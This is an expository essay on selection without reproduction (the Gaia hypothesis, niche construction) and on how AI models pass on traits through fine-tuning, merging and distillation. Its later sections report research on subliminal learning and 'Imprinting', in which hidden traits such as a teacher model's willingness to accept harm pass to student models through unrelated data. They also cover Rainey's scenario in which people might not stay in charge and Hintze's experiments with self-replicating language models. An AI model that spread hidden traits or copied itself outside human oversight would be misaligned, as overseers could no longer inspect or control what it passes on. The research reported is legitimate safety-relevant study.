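Unlike bacteria, clusters of yeast and body cells, the biosphere (all life on Earth) leaves no descendants, and it is the only known one. Yet Earth has stayed habitable for about four billion years despite a steadily brightening Sun and large meteorite strikes. In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that life is responsible. According to their *Gaia hypothesis*, organisms and their surroundings form a system that regulates the planet's temperature and atmosphere, much as a mammal regulates its own temperature. They described this regulation as "by and for the biosphere".

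Few people dispute that life affects the climate and the air. The dispute is over whether life regulates them for the benefit of the biosphere. Life might keep the planet habitable only as a lucky side effect of what organisms do for themselves. If the regulation exists because it benefits the biosphere, it needs the kind of explanation that biologists give for a kidney, which is natural selection.

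### One planet with no offspring

The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first book on Gaia in 1981. In a passage that *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* quotes, he reasoned that if selection produced Gaia, organisms that help maintain it must leave more offspring than those that don't, and he saw no reason to think they do. Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that selection for planetary regulation would require many biospheres, some of which had died because they regulated themselves badly, and that the successful ones would also have to reproduce.

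Selection among organisms doesn't obviously favor traits that benefit the whole biosphere. An alga that spent a tenth of its energy making a gas that cools the planet would face a prisoner's dilemma. Algae that made no gas would get the same cooling and grow faster, so the gas-makers would decline.

Lovelock and Andrew Watson replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of a planet with only black and white daisies. In the cold, black daisies do better because they absorb sunlight, and as they spread they warm the planet. In the heat, white daisies spread and cool it. The temperature stays fairly steady without any daisy making a sacrifice. But Lenton, Daines and colleagues, in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, call Daisyworld a special case, because the traits that help a daisy also happen to regulate the planet. The model doesn't explain why a planet would have organisms whose traits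 do both.

### Survival without offspring

Doolittle has since changed his mind. In 2014 he considered a population of things that never reproduce or compete, but that change over time and differ in how long they last. Some happen to acquire features that make them harder to destroy. The others disappear sooner, so these features become more common among the survivors. The things that have lasted longest have also had the most time to acquire more of them. Doolittle argued that we should expect even a single long-lived biosphere to have accumulated such features.

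His main example is lateral gene transfer, in which microbes acquire genes from unrelated cells. It probably evolved because it helps the viruses and small loops of DNA that carry the genes. But it also lets communities of microbes adjust quickly to drastic change, which may have helped life as a whole to survive. Gene transfer would then have arisen through lower-level selection and still exist because the biosphere survived.

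Others had already linked selection to persistence. Dawkins described the survival of the fittest as a special case of the survival of the stable, and in 1989 the biologist Leigh Van Valen treated the survival of the more durable minerals as a kind of natural selection. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argued that fitness is about persisting, and that reproduction is only one way to persist. His example was a quaking aspen grove like Pando.

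Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, objects that a grove can adapt only because its stems produce more stems. The example therefore still includes reproduction, of the stems rather than the grove. If nothing in a population reproduces, its members can only disappear, and the population will probably die out before any member accumulates many improvements.

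Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, looks for the missing population in the distant past. All known life descends from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). LUCA was already a sophisticated cell, so it must have had rivals whose descendants all died out. An ancestor and all its descendants form a *clade*, which cannot reproduce but can outlast other clades. Doolittle suggests that LUCA's clade survived partly because its members could exchange genes and eat one another. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that this could be natural selection, but point out that the rival clades must have disappeared very early, before most of the traits that the Gaia hypothesis is supposed to explain had evolved.

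### Twenty features, with and without copying

Selection is much less effective without copying, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a stable system needs 20 features, and each feature comes in ten equally likely variants, only one of which is right. A system assembled at random has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of having all 20 right, so selection by survival alone would need about 10²⁰ independent candidates to find one. If every galaxy had a hundred billion planets, that would be the number of planets in a billion galaxies.

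Now suppose that survivors leave copies, that each new copy differs in one feature, and that copies with more correct features last longer. Getting a particular feature right takes ten trials on average, so getting all 20 right takes about 200 if the changes go to one feature at a time until it is right. If the changes fall on the 20 features at random, many are wasted on features that are already correct, and the average rises to about 720. That is still tiny compared with 10²⁰.

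The calculation also assumes that each feature helps on its own. If the features help only in pairs, there are ten pairs with 100 combinations each, and finding them one pair at a time takes about 1,000 trials. If nothing helps until all 20 are right, copying survivors gives no advantage, and the search again takes about 10²⁰ trials.

Sorting without copying can still find candidates that are much better than average. A random candidate has two features right on average. If every correct feature makes a candidate last longer, the longest-lived of a million candidates will probably have ten or eleven right. The number of candidates needed rises steeply after that, and finding one with 15 right would take about 100 billion.

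### Memory and regeneration

Papale revises Lewontin's conditions to separate reproduction from what copying does for selection. In his account, a minimal form of natural selection requires only *memory* and variation that affects fitness. A population has memory if its mix of types depends on its earlier mix. A population of things that merely last has memory because the survivors are still there. To build adaptations, selection also needs *regeneration*, the population's ability to maintain or increase its numbers by any process that makes new members. In the 20-feature example, memory preserves the features that are already right, and regeneration supplies new candidates that have them.

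Neither condition requires parents. Papale borrows the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau's thought experiment in which a machine makes bacteria, records which types do well, and uses the records to make the next batch. Improvements can accumulate even though no bacterium descends from another. In a more realistic model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, animals acquire their microbes at random from a shared pool. Animals with helpful microbes contribute more microbes to it, so the helpful ones become more common, although no combination of animal and microbes has a particular pair of parents.

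Critics reply that none of the real cases shows selection building adaptations without lineages. Roughgarden's animals and microbes still reproduce, even if their combinations do not. Charbonneau's machine does without parents, but only because its records function as heredity. These examples are useful for thinking about the biosphere because they show that the whole doesn't have to reproduce. But something still has to preserve what worked and make more of it.

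Doolittle and his colleagues have tried to find this in processes such as the nitrogen cycle, in which different microbes convert nitrogen from one form to another. In their slogan, "it's the song, not the singer", the cycle is the song and the microbes that carry out its steps are the singers. If one species disappears, another can take over its step, because the cycle still supplies the chemicals that such a species lives on. Over time, the cycle also favours the evolution of more species that can take part in it.

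Papale thinks this moves the problem without solving it, since the evolution of the cells that carry out the cycle could explain it. Hermida and Okasha also point to a practical difficulty, taken from Doolittle's own work. Selection between two nitrogen cycles makes sense only if they are rival variants, and it is hard to decide whether they are rivals or parts of one larger cycle.

### A planet that starts again

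A single system can also go through many arrangements one after another, which Lenton and colleagues call *sequential selection*. They trace the idea to the homeostat, a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Whenever the four variables it controlled left a set range, the machine kept rewiring itself at random until it reached a stable arrangement.

Something similar could happen on Earth if a new kind of organism made conditions worse. It might, for example, help cause a "snowball Earth", in which ice covers nearly the whole planet and life survives only in a few places such as hot springs. The harmful organisms decline along with the rest, and the survivors form a new arrangement. This also soon collapses if it is unstable, and otherwise lasts until something disrupts it. Lenton and colleagues describe the process as "satisficing rather than optimising",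 since it produces arrangements that are good enough but can't refine them.

Researchers have built several computer models of such planets. In Greenhouse world, organisms change the temperature of a shared atmosphere, and new species occasionally arrive. The system typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before a new species drove everything extinct. In another model, the number of possible stable states grew exponentially with the number of environmental variables, but the chance of being in a habitable one fell. A third, the Flask model, consistently produced communities of microbes that recycle nutrients, but ordinary selection among the microbes explains that result, so it doesn't show what selection by persistence can do alone.

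A planet can also seem to have improved when it hasn't. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) shows this with dice. Each roll represents a stable period, and the number rolled is how many steps the period lasts. Suppose we roll many ten-sided dice once and remove each when its time is up. The average starts at 5.5. By the sixth step, only dice showing 6 to 10 remain, and the average is 8, although no die has changed. If we instead roll one die repeatedly and look at it at a random moment, we see 7 on average because high numbers last longer, but the next roll will still average 5.5.

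Real improvement requires memory. In one of their games, a die starts with one side and gains another each time its highest number comes up. The average number showing after t steps is

(2∛(6t) + 1) / 3,

which is about 12 after 1,000 steps and about 120 after a million. Arthur and Nicholson compare the extra sides to the diversity that survives a collapse, for instance as dormant microbes. The improvement is genuine but slow. It also depends on the rule that every new side is higher than the old ones, and nothing guarantees that new species will make a real planet more stable.

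Memory also changes the result for the 20 features. Suppose that a single planet acquires them one at a time, and that every wrong variant is fatal. Its chance of getting all 20 right is again 1 in 10²⁰. But suppose that it usually loses the wrong variant, keeps the features it already had right, and tries again, so that only one mistake in 20 is fatal. This is roughly the risk in Greenhouse world. The chance of getting one feature right before the planet dies is then

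0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69,

and the chance of getting all 20 is 0.69²⁰, or about 1 in 1,700. Repair therefore reduces the number of planets needed from 10²⁰ to a couple of thousand, without any planet making a copy of itself. Recruiting new species to replace lost ones could have the same effect. But the useful species have to survive each disaster and multiply again afterwards, so the planet avoids the need to reproduce only because its inhabitants do it.

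### Whether this is natural selection

Many philosophers have thought that sorting by survival is not really selection. Okasha wrote in 2006 that atoms differ in their chance of decaying and buildings in their chance of being demolished, but that natural selection is an interesting idea only for things that reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considered survival without reproduction at most a weak Darwinian process, because a type can then become relatively more common only as others disappear.

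Hermida and Okasha are more sympathetic. They accept that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction or competition, and that a feature can be an adaptation of a larger system even if it arose as a by-product of selection among the system's parts. But they insist that selection requires a population, which a single biosphere does not provide.

Their argument relies on a comparison by the philosopher Elliott Sober. If all the children in a class are good at music, each child may have had intensive training, or the school may have admitted only children who passed a music exam. The training explains how these children became musical, while the exam explains why the class contains these children and not others. Natural selection works like the exam, but sequential selection is more like the training because it explains how one planet changed.

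Hermida and Okasha also doubt that anyone could distinguish selection from luck in a single case. A biosphere may acquire a stabilizing feature and then survive for a billion years, but it might have survived anyway. Similarly, if a coin biased toward heads lands heads on its only toss, nobody can tell whether the bias was responsible. If they are right, regulating the climate is not a selected-effect function of any part of the biosphere, although it can still be a causal-role function.

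Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, defend the Gaia hypothesis but don't think it matters whether the process counts as Darwinian. They call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", because whatever survives must have properties that let it survive. Selection by survival explains more if the surviving things also change. In their view, a theory of Gaia has to be consistent with evolutionary biology but doesn't have to follow from it, just as forecasters don't derive the weather from quantum mechanics.

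This is a reasonable answer to what to call the process, but it doesn't provide more planets to study, though astronomers might eventually find some. Arthur and Nicholson predict that, if planets have the right kind of memory, older inhabited planets should on average show stronger chemical signs of life. Testing this would take a large catalogue of inhabited planets of known age, and Earth is the only one confirmed so far.

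### Minerals and stars

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), including the mineralogist Robert Hazen, extend selection much further. They propose a new law of nature that covers minerals and stars as well as life. They argue that a system evolves when its components can combine in many ways and some combinations are selected for what they do. They name three sources of selection: static persistence, as when a crystal lasts; dynamic persistence, as when a star keeps burning; and the generation of novelty.

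They measure the result by functional information, which has the same form as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization but ranks arrangements by how well they perform a function. The system with all 20 features right has about 66 bits of functional information. According to their law, functional information increases when many arrangements undergo selection for a function. As evidence, they note that the solar system began with about 20 minerals, while mineralogists now know of nearly 6,000 on Earth.

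The measure also has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because somebody has to choose the function. A hard crystal scores well if the chosen function is resisting wear and badly if it is dissolving in water, and neither is obviously the crystal's function.

A greater variety of minerals is also not evidence of cumulative selection. Many new minerals formed because conditions changed, for instance when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air. A crystal that lasts for a billion years doesn't make later crystals more durable.

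Stars come closer to meeting Papale's conditions, because they scatter heavy elements that later stars and planets incorporate. But the longest-lived stars are small and contribute the least to later generations. Much of the heavy material comes from massive stars that burn out within tens of millions of years.

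## Earthworms and beavers: niche construction

Earthworms have kidneys that resemble those of freshwater animals, which constantly absorb water through their skin and get rid of it as large amounts of dilute urine. Most land animals need to save water, and insects and reptiles have evolved organs that do so, but earthworms have not. This makes earthworms an awkward case for George Williams's 1992 claim that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa".

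In *The Extended Organism* (2000), the physiologist J. Scott Turner explained how they manage. Soil holds water in the pores between its particles, and the narrower the pore, the harder it is to draw the water out. A pore a hundredth of a millimetre wide holds its water ten times as tightly as one a tenth of a millimetre wide. Worms tunnel through the soil, drag leaves into it and stick its particles together into crumbs with mucus. This creates more wide pores, from which the worms can absorb enough water to replace what they lose. On Turner's account, the soil does part of the work that a land animal's kidneys would otherwise have to do. In his last book, published in 1881, Darwin estimated that in many parts of England worms bring more than ten tons of earth per acre to the surface every year.

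Turner inferred this history from how living worms function, since nobody has watched worms evolve in soil they couldn't alter. But if he is right, earthworms removed much of the selection for water-saving kidneys by changing the soil.

Beavers change their surroundings more visibly. A dam turns a stretch of stream into a pond, where the beavers can build a lodge with underwater entrances that keep out most predators. Living in a pond favours different teeth, fur, feet and habits than living on a riverbank, so the dam affects selection on much of the beaver's body and behaviour. The dam also affects other species by drowning some plants, slowing the water and changing how nutrients move through the stream.

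In *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996) define the term as the ways organisms partly create and partly destroy their own niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. This includes choosing a place to live as well as building one. They argue that biologists usually treat the environment as a fixed template to which selection fits organisms, and so overlook how organisms in turn affect selection.

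### Lewontin's equations

Richard Lewontin had expressed the same criticism in two pairs of equations in 1983. Let O stand for the traits of the organisms and E for the state of their environment. He summarized the usual view as

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E).

The upper equation means that the rate at which organisms change depends on what they are like now and on their environment. The lower one means that the environment changes only according to its own state, as the climate does when it responds to the Sun and the oceans. Lewontin proposed replacing this pair with

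dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E).

Now the environment's rate of change also depends on the organisms. For example, rain and frost change the soil, but so do worms, and the altered soil then affects which worms do best. Neither equation can be solved separately, because each contains a quantity that the other changes.

The equations make no predictions until someone specifies f and g, and the older pair is good enough for some environmental conditions, such as the length of the winter, which a beaver doesn't affect. But where organisms have large effects on their environment, Wright's picture of a population climbing a fixed landscape is misleading. According to *Moving away from misleading metaphors*, Lewontin compared moving across the landscape to walking on a trampoline, because each step changes the shape of the surface.

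### Ecological inheritance

A beaver family may maintain a dam and lodge for longer than any one beaver lives. The young then inherit a pond as well as genes, along with the selection pressures of living in a pond. Odling-Smee and his colleagues call this *ecological inheritance*. It differs from genetic inheritance because the pond also affects animals unrelated to the beavers that made it.

In models published in 1996 and 1999, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman studied how such a legacy affects evolution. Their imaginary organisms have two genes. One affects how much an organism adds to or takes from a resource in its surroundings. The other affects fitness in a way that depends on how much of the resource there is. That amount depends on what the population has done over many generations and on outside processes that replenish or deplete the resource.

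A simplified model shows why the response to selection can come late. Suppose the amount of the resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the average share of the population that produced it over the last 20 generations. A variant of the second gene is harmful when the amount is below one half and useful when it is above, and the effect grows with the distance from one half. If nobody has produced the resource before and everyone suddenly starts, the amount rises by one twentieth per generation. For ten generations selection continues to act against the variant, although the whole population is already producing the resource that will make it useful. The variant then needs about another ten generations to return to its original frequency.

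The delay also works in the other direction. If a population stops producing the resource after doing so for a long time, selection favours the variant for ten more generations while the supply runs down. The variant may be very common by the time it starts to become harmful.

A trait for producing the resource can also spread when it harms the producer more than it helps. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014), in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, cite models in which such a trait takes over a population by hitchhiking. If offspring settle close to their parents, the descendants of producers tend to live where the resource is plentiful. Genetic variants that do well there multiply among these descendants, and the trait spreads along with those variants, much as the red-colony mutation did in one of Lenski's populations. If offspring scattered at random, organisms that produced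 nothing would benefit just as much without the harm of producing the resource, like the algae that make no cooling gas.

### Dung beetles without their brood balls

Models like these show what niche construction could do. Researchers have tested its effects in real animals by preventing dung beetles from doing it. A mother beetle buries a ball of dung with a single egg inside and leaves a small deposit of her own excrement, which contains gut microbes, for the larva to eat. As the larva eats, it works over the dung and spreads its own excrement and microbes through it.

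In experiments reported in 2020, Guillaume Dury, Armin Moczek and Daniel Schwab disrupted the modifications made by the mother, the larva, or both in the bull-headed dung beetle. Each kind of modification led to larger adults. Losing both reduced survival by more than expected from the effects of losing each alone. They compared beetles from the eastern United States and Western Australia, both places where people introduced the species in the twentieth century. In the Australian beetles only, the larva's own modifications compensated for a poor start from the mother, as measured by development time. The two populations may therefore have begun to evolve to rely on niche construction to different degrees.

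These experiments show that the modifications help the beetles. In 2024 Patrick Rohner and Moczek tested whether the modifications also affect the beetles' evolution. They deprived gazelle dung beetle larvae of both their mothers' microbes and the chance to modify their surroundings, then estimated how much of the variation among larvae was genetic. Heritable variation increased in development time but not in body size. In an ordinary brood ball, then, some genetic differences have little effect, so selection can't act on them. These differences could accumulate and begin to matter if the beetles moved to a place they were less able to modify.

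### Selection in constructed environments

If animals generally protect themselves from the weather and other hazards in this way, selection should be weaker and steadier where they control the conditions. In *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler (2017) argued that organisms reliably produce particular environmental conditions and so consistently bias selection. In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on published studies of wild animals and plants.

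They collected 1,230 selection gradients. A selection gradient measures how strongly a trait affects fitness when the other measured traits are held constant. Fitness here means whatever aspect of survival or reproduction a study recorded. Two researchers who had not previously published on the subject classified each gradient, without seeing its value, by whether the selection came mainly from something that organisms had built or chosen, such as a nest or burrow, from something they didn't control, or from a mixture. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly.

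Selection varied much less from year to year where organisms had at least some control over its source. The 99% credible intervals for the two groups did not overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if the model and the classification are right. The difference remained when Clark and colleagues counted only physical structures, and when a different species had done the building. Nile monitors, for example, lay their eggs in termite mounds and benefit from the steady temperature that the termites maintain. Selection was also weaker where organisms had at least some control over its source, but the estimates for the two groups overlapped.

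Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional, and parts of it rest on little data. Of the 1,045 gradients that measured change between years, only 48 came from clearly constructed sources, all in three studies, and another 463 came from mixed sources. The comparison between places used 257 gradients, and its result reversed when the team included only studies with both kinds of source. The team classified sources mostly by what the original researchers believed was causing the selection, and those beliefs may have been wrong. They found only eight gradients for new kinds of environmental change, too few to test a further prediction that such changes can strengthen selection.

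### Process or effect

A sceptic could accept all of these results. A warm nest reduces selection for chicks that can withstand cold, and the birds build warm nests because selection favoured their ancestors for doing so. Richard Dawkins had argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that a gene's effects don't end at the animal's skin, so a dam is part of the beaver's phenotype just as its teeth are. If genes that lead to better dams leave more copies, dams evolve by ordinary selection. In 2004 he wrote that biologists should abandon the phrase "niche construction" because it lumps adaptations such as dams together with accidental by-products.

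Scott-Phillips and colleagues, a group made up of Laland and four sceptics, wrote an article in which each side of the dispute stated its case. Both sides agreed that organisms change their surroundings, that biologists had studied this since Darwin, and that standard theory could in principle make any prediction that niche construction theory makes. They disagreed about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right.

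The sceptics define evolution as change in gene frequencies and recognize four processes that cause it: selection, drift, mutation and migration. They see niche construction as one of many possible causes of selection, like a change in climate. Their test case is the ability of some adults to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. This ability is common mainly in populations with a history of dairy farming. Farming put more milk in people's diets, and selection then favoured the genes for digesting it.

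Laland thinks this explanation is correct but incomplete. Farming came first, and people did not farm because they had a gene for it, so earlier selection doesn't explain why the environment changed. Unlike a change in climate, dairy farming depended on what people did and could change in response to the evolution it caused. He also points to by-products that fall outside Dawkins's theory, such as seabird droppings, which have turned shrubland on some islands into grassland even though fertilizing grass is not an adaptation of the birds.

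The sceptics' strongest point is that niche construction has no equivalent of the sorting that makes selection produce adaptations. Organisms can make their surroundings worse, as when parasites compete for a host's resources and kill it sooner. Laland replies that an organism's activities must usually benefit it in the short term, or it would not survive. But this is largely because selection has eliminated organisms with harmful habits, so his reply depends partly on selection, the process he wants to rank niche construction alongside.

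The Price equation helps to separate the two claims. Niche construction changes the fitnesses that go into the equation, and the resulting change in the population appears in the selection part, which fits the sceptics' way of counting processes. But the equation doesn't predict those fitnesses. To predict them for beavers over a hundred generations, a biologist has to know what the dams will do to the stream, so niche construction belongs in the explanation even if it isn't a separate process. *The American Naturalist* published the analysis by Clark and colleagues six years after this exchange, and Laland acknowledged in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that his view of niche construction as an evolutionary process "remains contentious".

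### Direction without foresight

Niche construction can give evolution a direction in a limited sense. If beavers build ponds generation after generation, selection will consistently favour traits that suit life in a pond. *Evolutionary significance of niche construction*, an account by supporters of the theory, attributes this regularity largely to earlier selection, along with what organisms learn during their lives. But the direction is local, and it can create problems for the beavers. A pond gradually fills with sediment and the beavers use up the trees within reach, so they often have to leave.

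A beaver can build a dam without knowing what the pond will do to its descendants, or even having a pond in mind. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that captive beavers would pile material against a loudspeaker that played the sound of running water. Like *E. coli* in methyl-aspartate, they were responding to the cue alone. In a stream, that sound usually comes from a leak, so covering its source usually repairs the dam.

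Humans plan, but their planning doesn't give selection foresight either. The first dairy farmers may have thought carefully about their herds and next winter's food, but they could not have been trying to spread a gene for digesting lactose. Selection on that gene depended only on who survived and had children in the environment that dairy farming had created.

### When a built thing becomes part of an individual

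A dam can affect how beavers evolve for centuries without becoming part of a beaver. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey asks what would have to change for something a lineage has made to become part of a new kind of individual. Evolution has produced new individuals by combining old ones, as when single cells became multicellular organisms. Rainey uses the term *autogenic transition* for cases in which the new part comes from within the lineage. Maker and product would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as a unit, so that these units formed a Darwinian population.

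Rainey's preprint of the same title excluded dams because each generation has to rebuild them. The published article says instead that dams can outlast their builders but typically remain part of the environment and don't become part of how offspring develop. This is a better reason, since some young beavers inherit a dam. Most leave home, however, and those that build a dam elsewhere don't copy their parents' dam. An unusually good dam therefore doesn't lead to other dams with its particular features.

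Rainey thinks AI could meet the condition that dams do not meet. In one of his scenarios, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with other cells. In another, which he had already described in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), society requires everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device receives algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Families would then differ in their combinations of genes and software, and selection could act on those combinations. He warns that people might not end up in charge. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, but they have lost most of their genes and now largely depend on the cell's nucleus.

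A third kind of system, which persists and changes without reproducing, would affect selection on people but would not create a new individual. Rainey places current language models roughly in this category. Some of their output ends up in later training data and so alters the conditions for their successors, but this is closer to a beaver building a dam than to having offspring.

Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and heredity is the hardest of his conditions to meet. Companies now replace their models within months and supply the same one to millions of people, so a child's AI system would probably resemble other children's systems more than the one the child's parents used 25 years earlier. Unless parents handed down enough of their own settings and data to outweigh this, selection would have very little heritable variation in the software to act on.

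## Copying among AI models, prompts and agent scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its *weights*, often billions of numbers, hold what it has learned. Anyone with the weights file can copy the model exactly. Exact copying preserves every improvement, but AI systems can evolve by natural selection only if new variants also arise.

### How many errors a lineage can survive

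The earlier limit on copying errors, for a trait with a 5% advantage, is a special case of a condition that the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971. Suppose that one sequence of L bases, the master sequence, leaves σ times as many copies as any of its mutants, and that each base has a probability q of coming through correctly. Ignoring the rare mutations that restore a damaged sequence, the master sequence persists only if

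σq^L > 1,

so its length has to satisfy

L < ln σ / (−ln q) ≈ ln σ / (1 − q).

This limit is the *error threshold*. *E. coli* is far below it, but the first replicating molecules had no machinery for correcting errors. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* treats an error rate of 1% per base as optimistic for them, and even that rate allows a sequence of only about 100 bases. The maximum length grows only with the logarithm of the master sequence's advantage. At the same error rate, a master sequence that left ten times as many copies as its mutants could have about 230 bases, and one with a 5% advantage could have only four.

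*Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* accounts for harmless mutations by replacing q in the formula with q + (1 − q)λ, where λ is the share of mutations that are harmless. If half are harmless, the limit roughly doubles.

Beyond the threshold, errors destroy the master sequence faster than selection can multiply it. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes how, in Eigen's model, the master sequence then disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences. This creates a puzzle about the origin of life, which *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. More accurate copying seems to require proteins, but 100 bases can encode at most 33 amino acids, and a longer sequence would already need the accurate copying that its proteins were supposed to provide.

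AI systems have nearly the opposite problem, because computers copy files without errors and variation has to come from somewhere else.

### Seven ways to pass on a trait

Developers can *fine-tune* a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) or *merge* several models by combining their weights. They can also train one model on text generated by another. Some of a system's behaviour comes from outside the weights. Its *system prompt* is the standing text instructions the model receives before a task, and its *agent scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. The table's accuracy and cost entries are rough judgements.

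| Channel | What passes on | Source of variation | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a weight file | All the weights | None | Exact | Very low |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, with changes | New training data and settings | High at first; training then changes the copy | One training run, usually much cheaper than starting afresh |
| Merging | Parts or averages of several parents' weights | Choice of parents and proportions | Partial for each parent | Low |
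| Training on another model's outputs | Skills and habits that affect the outputs | Choice of outputs; chance; the student's own weights | Partial | Generating the outputs and a training run |
| System prompt | Written instructions | Edits by people or models | Exact text; its effect depends on the model | Very low |
| Scaffold code | Tools, memory and control loop | Edits by people or agents | Exact code; its effect depends on the model | Low to copy, higher to test changes |
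| Model-written text in later training data | Scattered facts, phrasing and habits | What people publish, collect and filter | Low | Little beyond the cost of training the later model |

Prompts are especially easy to copy and vary, so they are convenient for experiments on selection, such as one in a simulated market. But a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with its successor. A model, its prompt and its scaffold can also have separate ancestries, much as a young acacia usually doesn't get its ants from its parent tree, so it is not always clear what counts as an AI agent's offspring.

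Heredity is weakest when model-written text ends up in later training data. A new model learns from a mixture of sources, so it may not resemble any one earlier model more than the others. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) cites studies in which models trained over successive generations on other models' outputs lose what is rare in the original data and eventually collapse. Continually adding real data can prevent this.

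People still decide most of this copying, though researchers disagree about whether that will last.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest public record of fine-tuning is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models and links them to their parent models using the developers' own entries. One family began with an IBM model and grew to 147 members over five generations. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

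A comparison of models' metadata, the short structured descriptions that list details such as licence, languages and task, showed that related models were much more alike than pairs chosen at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were on average more like each other than like their parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose a model has 100 traits and each fine-tuned child differs from it in 15 of them, chosen at random. A child then shares 85 traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 72, because each has its own changes. If every developer instead changes the same 15 traits in the same way, siblings share all 100 traits with each other but still only 85 with the parent. Developers on Hugging Face evidently tend to make similar changes.

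A child model's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of cases, and its task differed in 23%. Licences tended to change from restrictive or commercial to more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Child models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift toward English, and their documentation was about half as long.

Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. In the Price equation, a consistent difference between parents and their own children is a *transmission bias*, which belongs to the transmission part rather than the selection part. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with them had more descendants, and comparing parents with their children can't show whether they did.

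The study also measures models' descriptions rather than their weights. A developer can enter a new licence without changing the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning software often writes the documentation, which includes a phrase such as "automatically generated" for about 30% of derived models. Siblings could look alike partly because their developers used the same software. The resemblance in metadata is therefore weak evidence about how behaviour passes from one model to another.

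The family comparisons leave out merged models, which are much rarer. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction because a merged model has two or more parents.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, measure behaviour directly. In one that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a system prompt told the teacher to love cats, and the teacher then continued sequences of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discarded any response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student fine-tuned on the rest sometimes came to prefer cats too, although it had seen neither the prompt nor any mention of cats. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe this odd result and try to explain it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA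 Artifact* (2026).

The preference slightly affects which numbers the teacher chooses. When training adjusts the student's weights to match those choices, it can also shift the student's preferences. Other researchers found that the effect depends on a few places in the text where the teacher and student would choose differently. Leaving these out of training removed the effect.

Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than Cloud and colleagues had, but also found it fragile. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was moderate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, one model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model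 that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. These tests used openly available models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

Ordinary answers seem to carry traits more robustly than numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one teacher, one more willing to accept a risk of harm when a business goal conflicted with people's safety, and the other less willing. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen used only the correct answers to train three smaller models, two of them from other companies.

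The students became better at answering such questions and also took on some of their teacher's attitude to harm. One of them, IBM's Granite, avoided the harmful option in 52% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other. When Tang and Yen excluded the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different words or symbols, the gap shrank from 23 percentage points to under 10. When the teachers were built from a second model, the effect was weaker, and Granite showed almost none. Which teacher the students learned from made no consistent difference to how often they complied with harmful requests.

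Training on more teacher-written examples can strengthen a hidden trait. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured effect more than quadrupled when the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 60,000.

A developer who picks a teacher model for its correct answers may also spread its other traits, much as the red-colony mutation spread in one of Lenski's populations. The developer may be unable to find those traits by reading the training data.

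### Language models that reproduce

In all these cases, people start the copying. Hintze asked whether a language model could instead produce its own offspring, with variation that the offspring inherit. He first used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. Each model writes a text, its *genome*, which is both a program for training a new model and the text that the new model learns to write. A closed environment runs the program but never edits the genome. Mutations arise because a language model chooses each character partly by chance and so sometimes makes mistakes.

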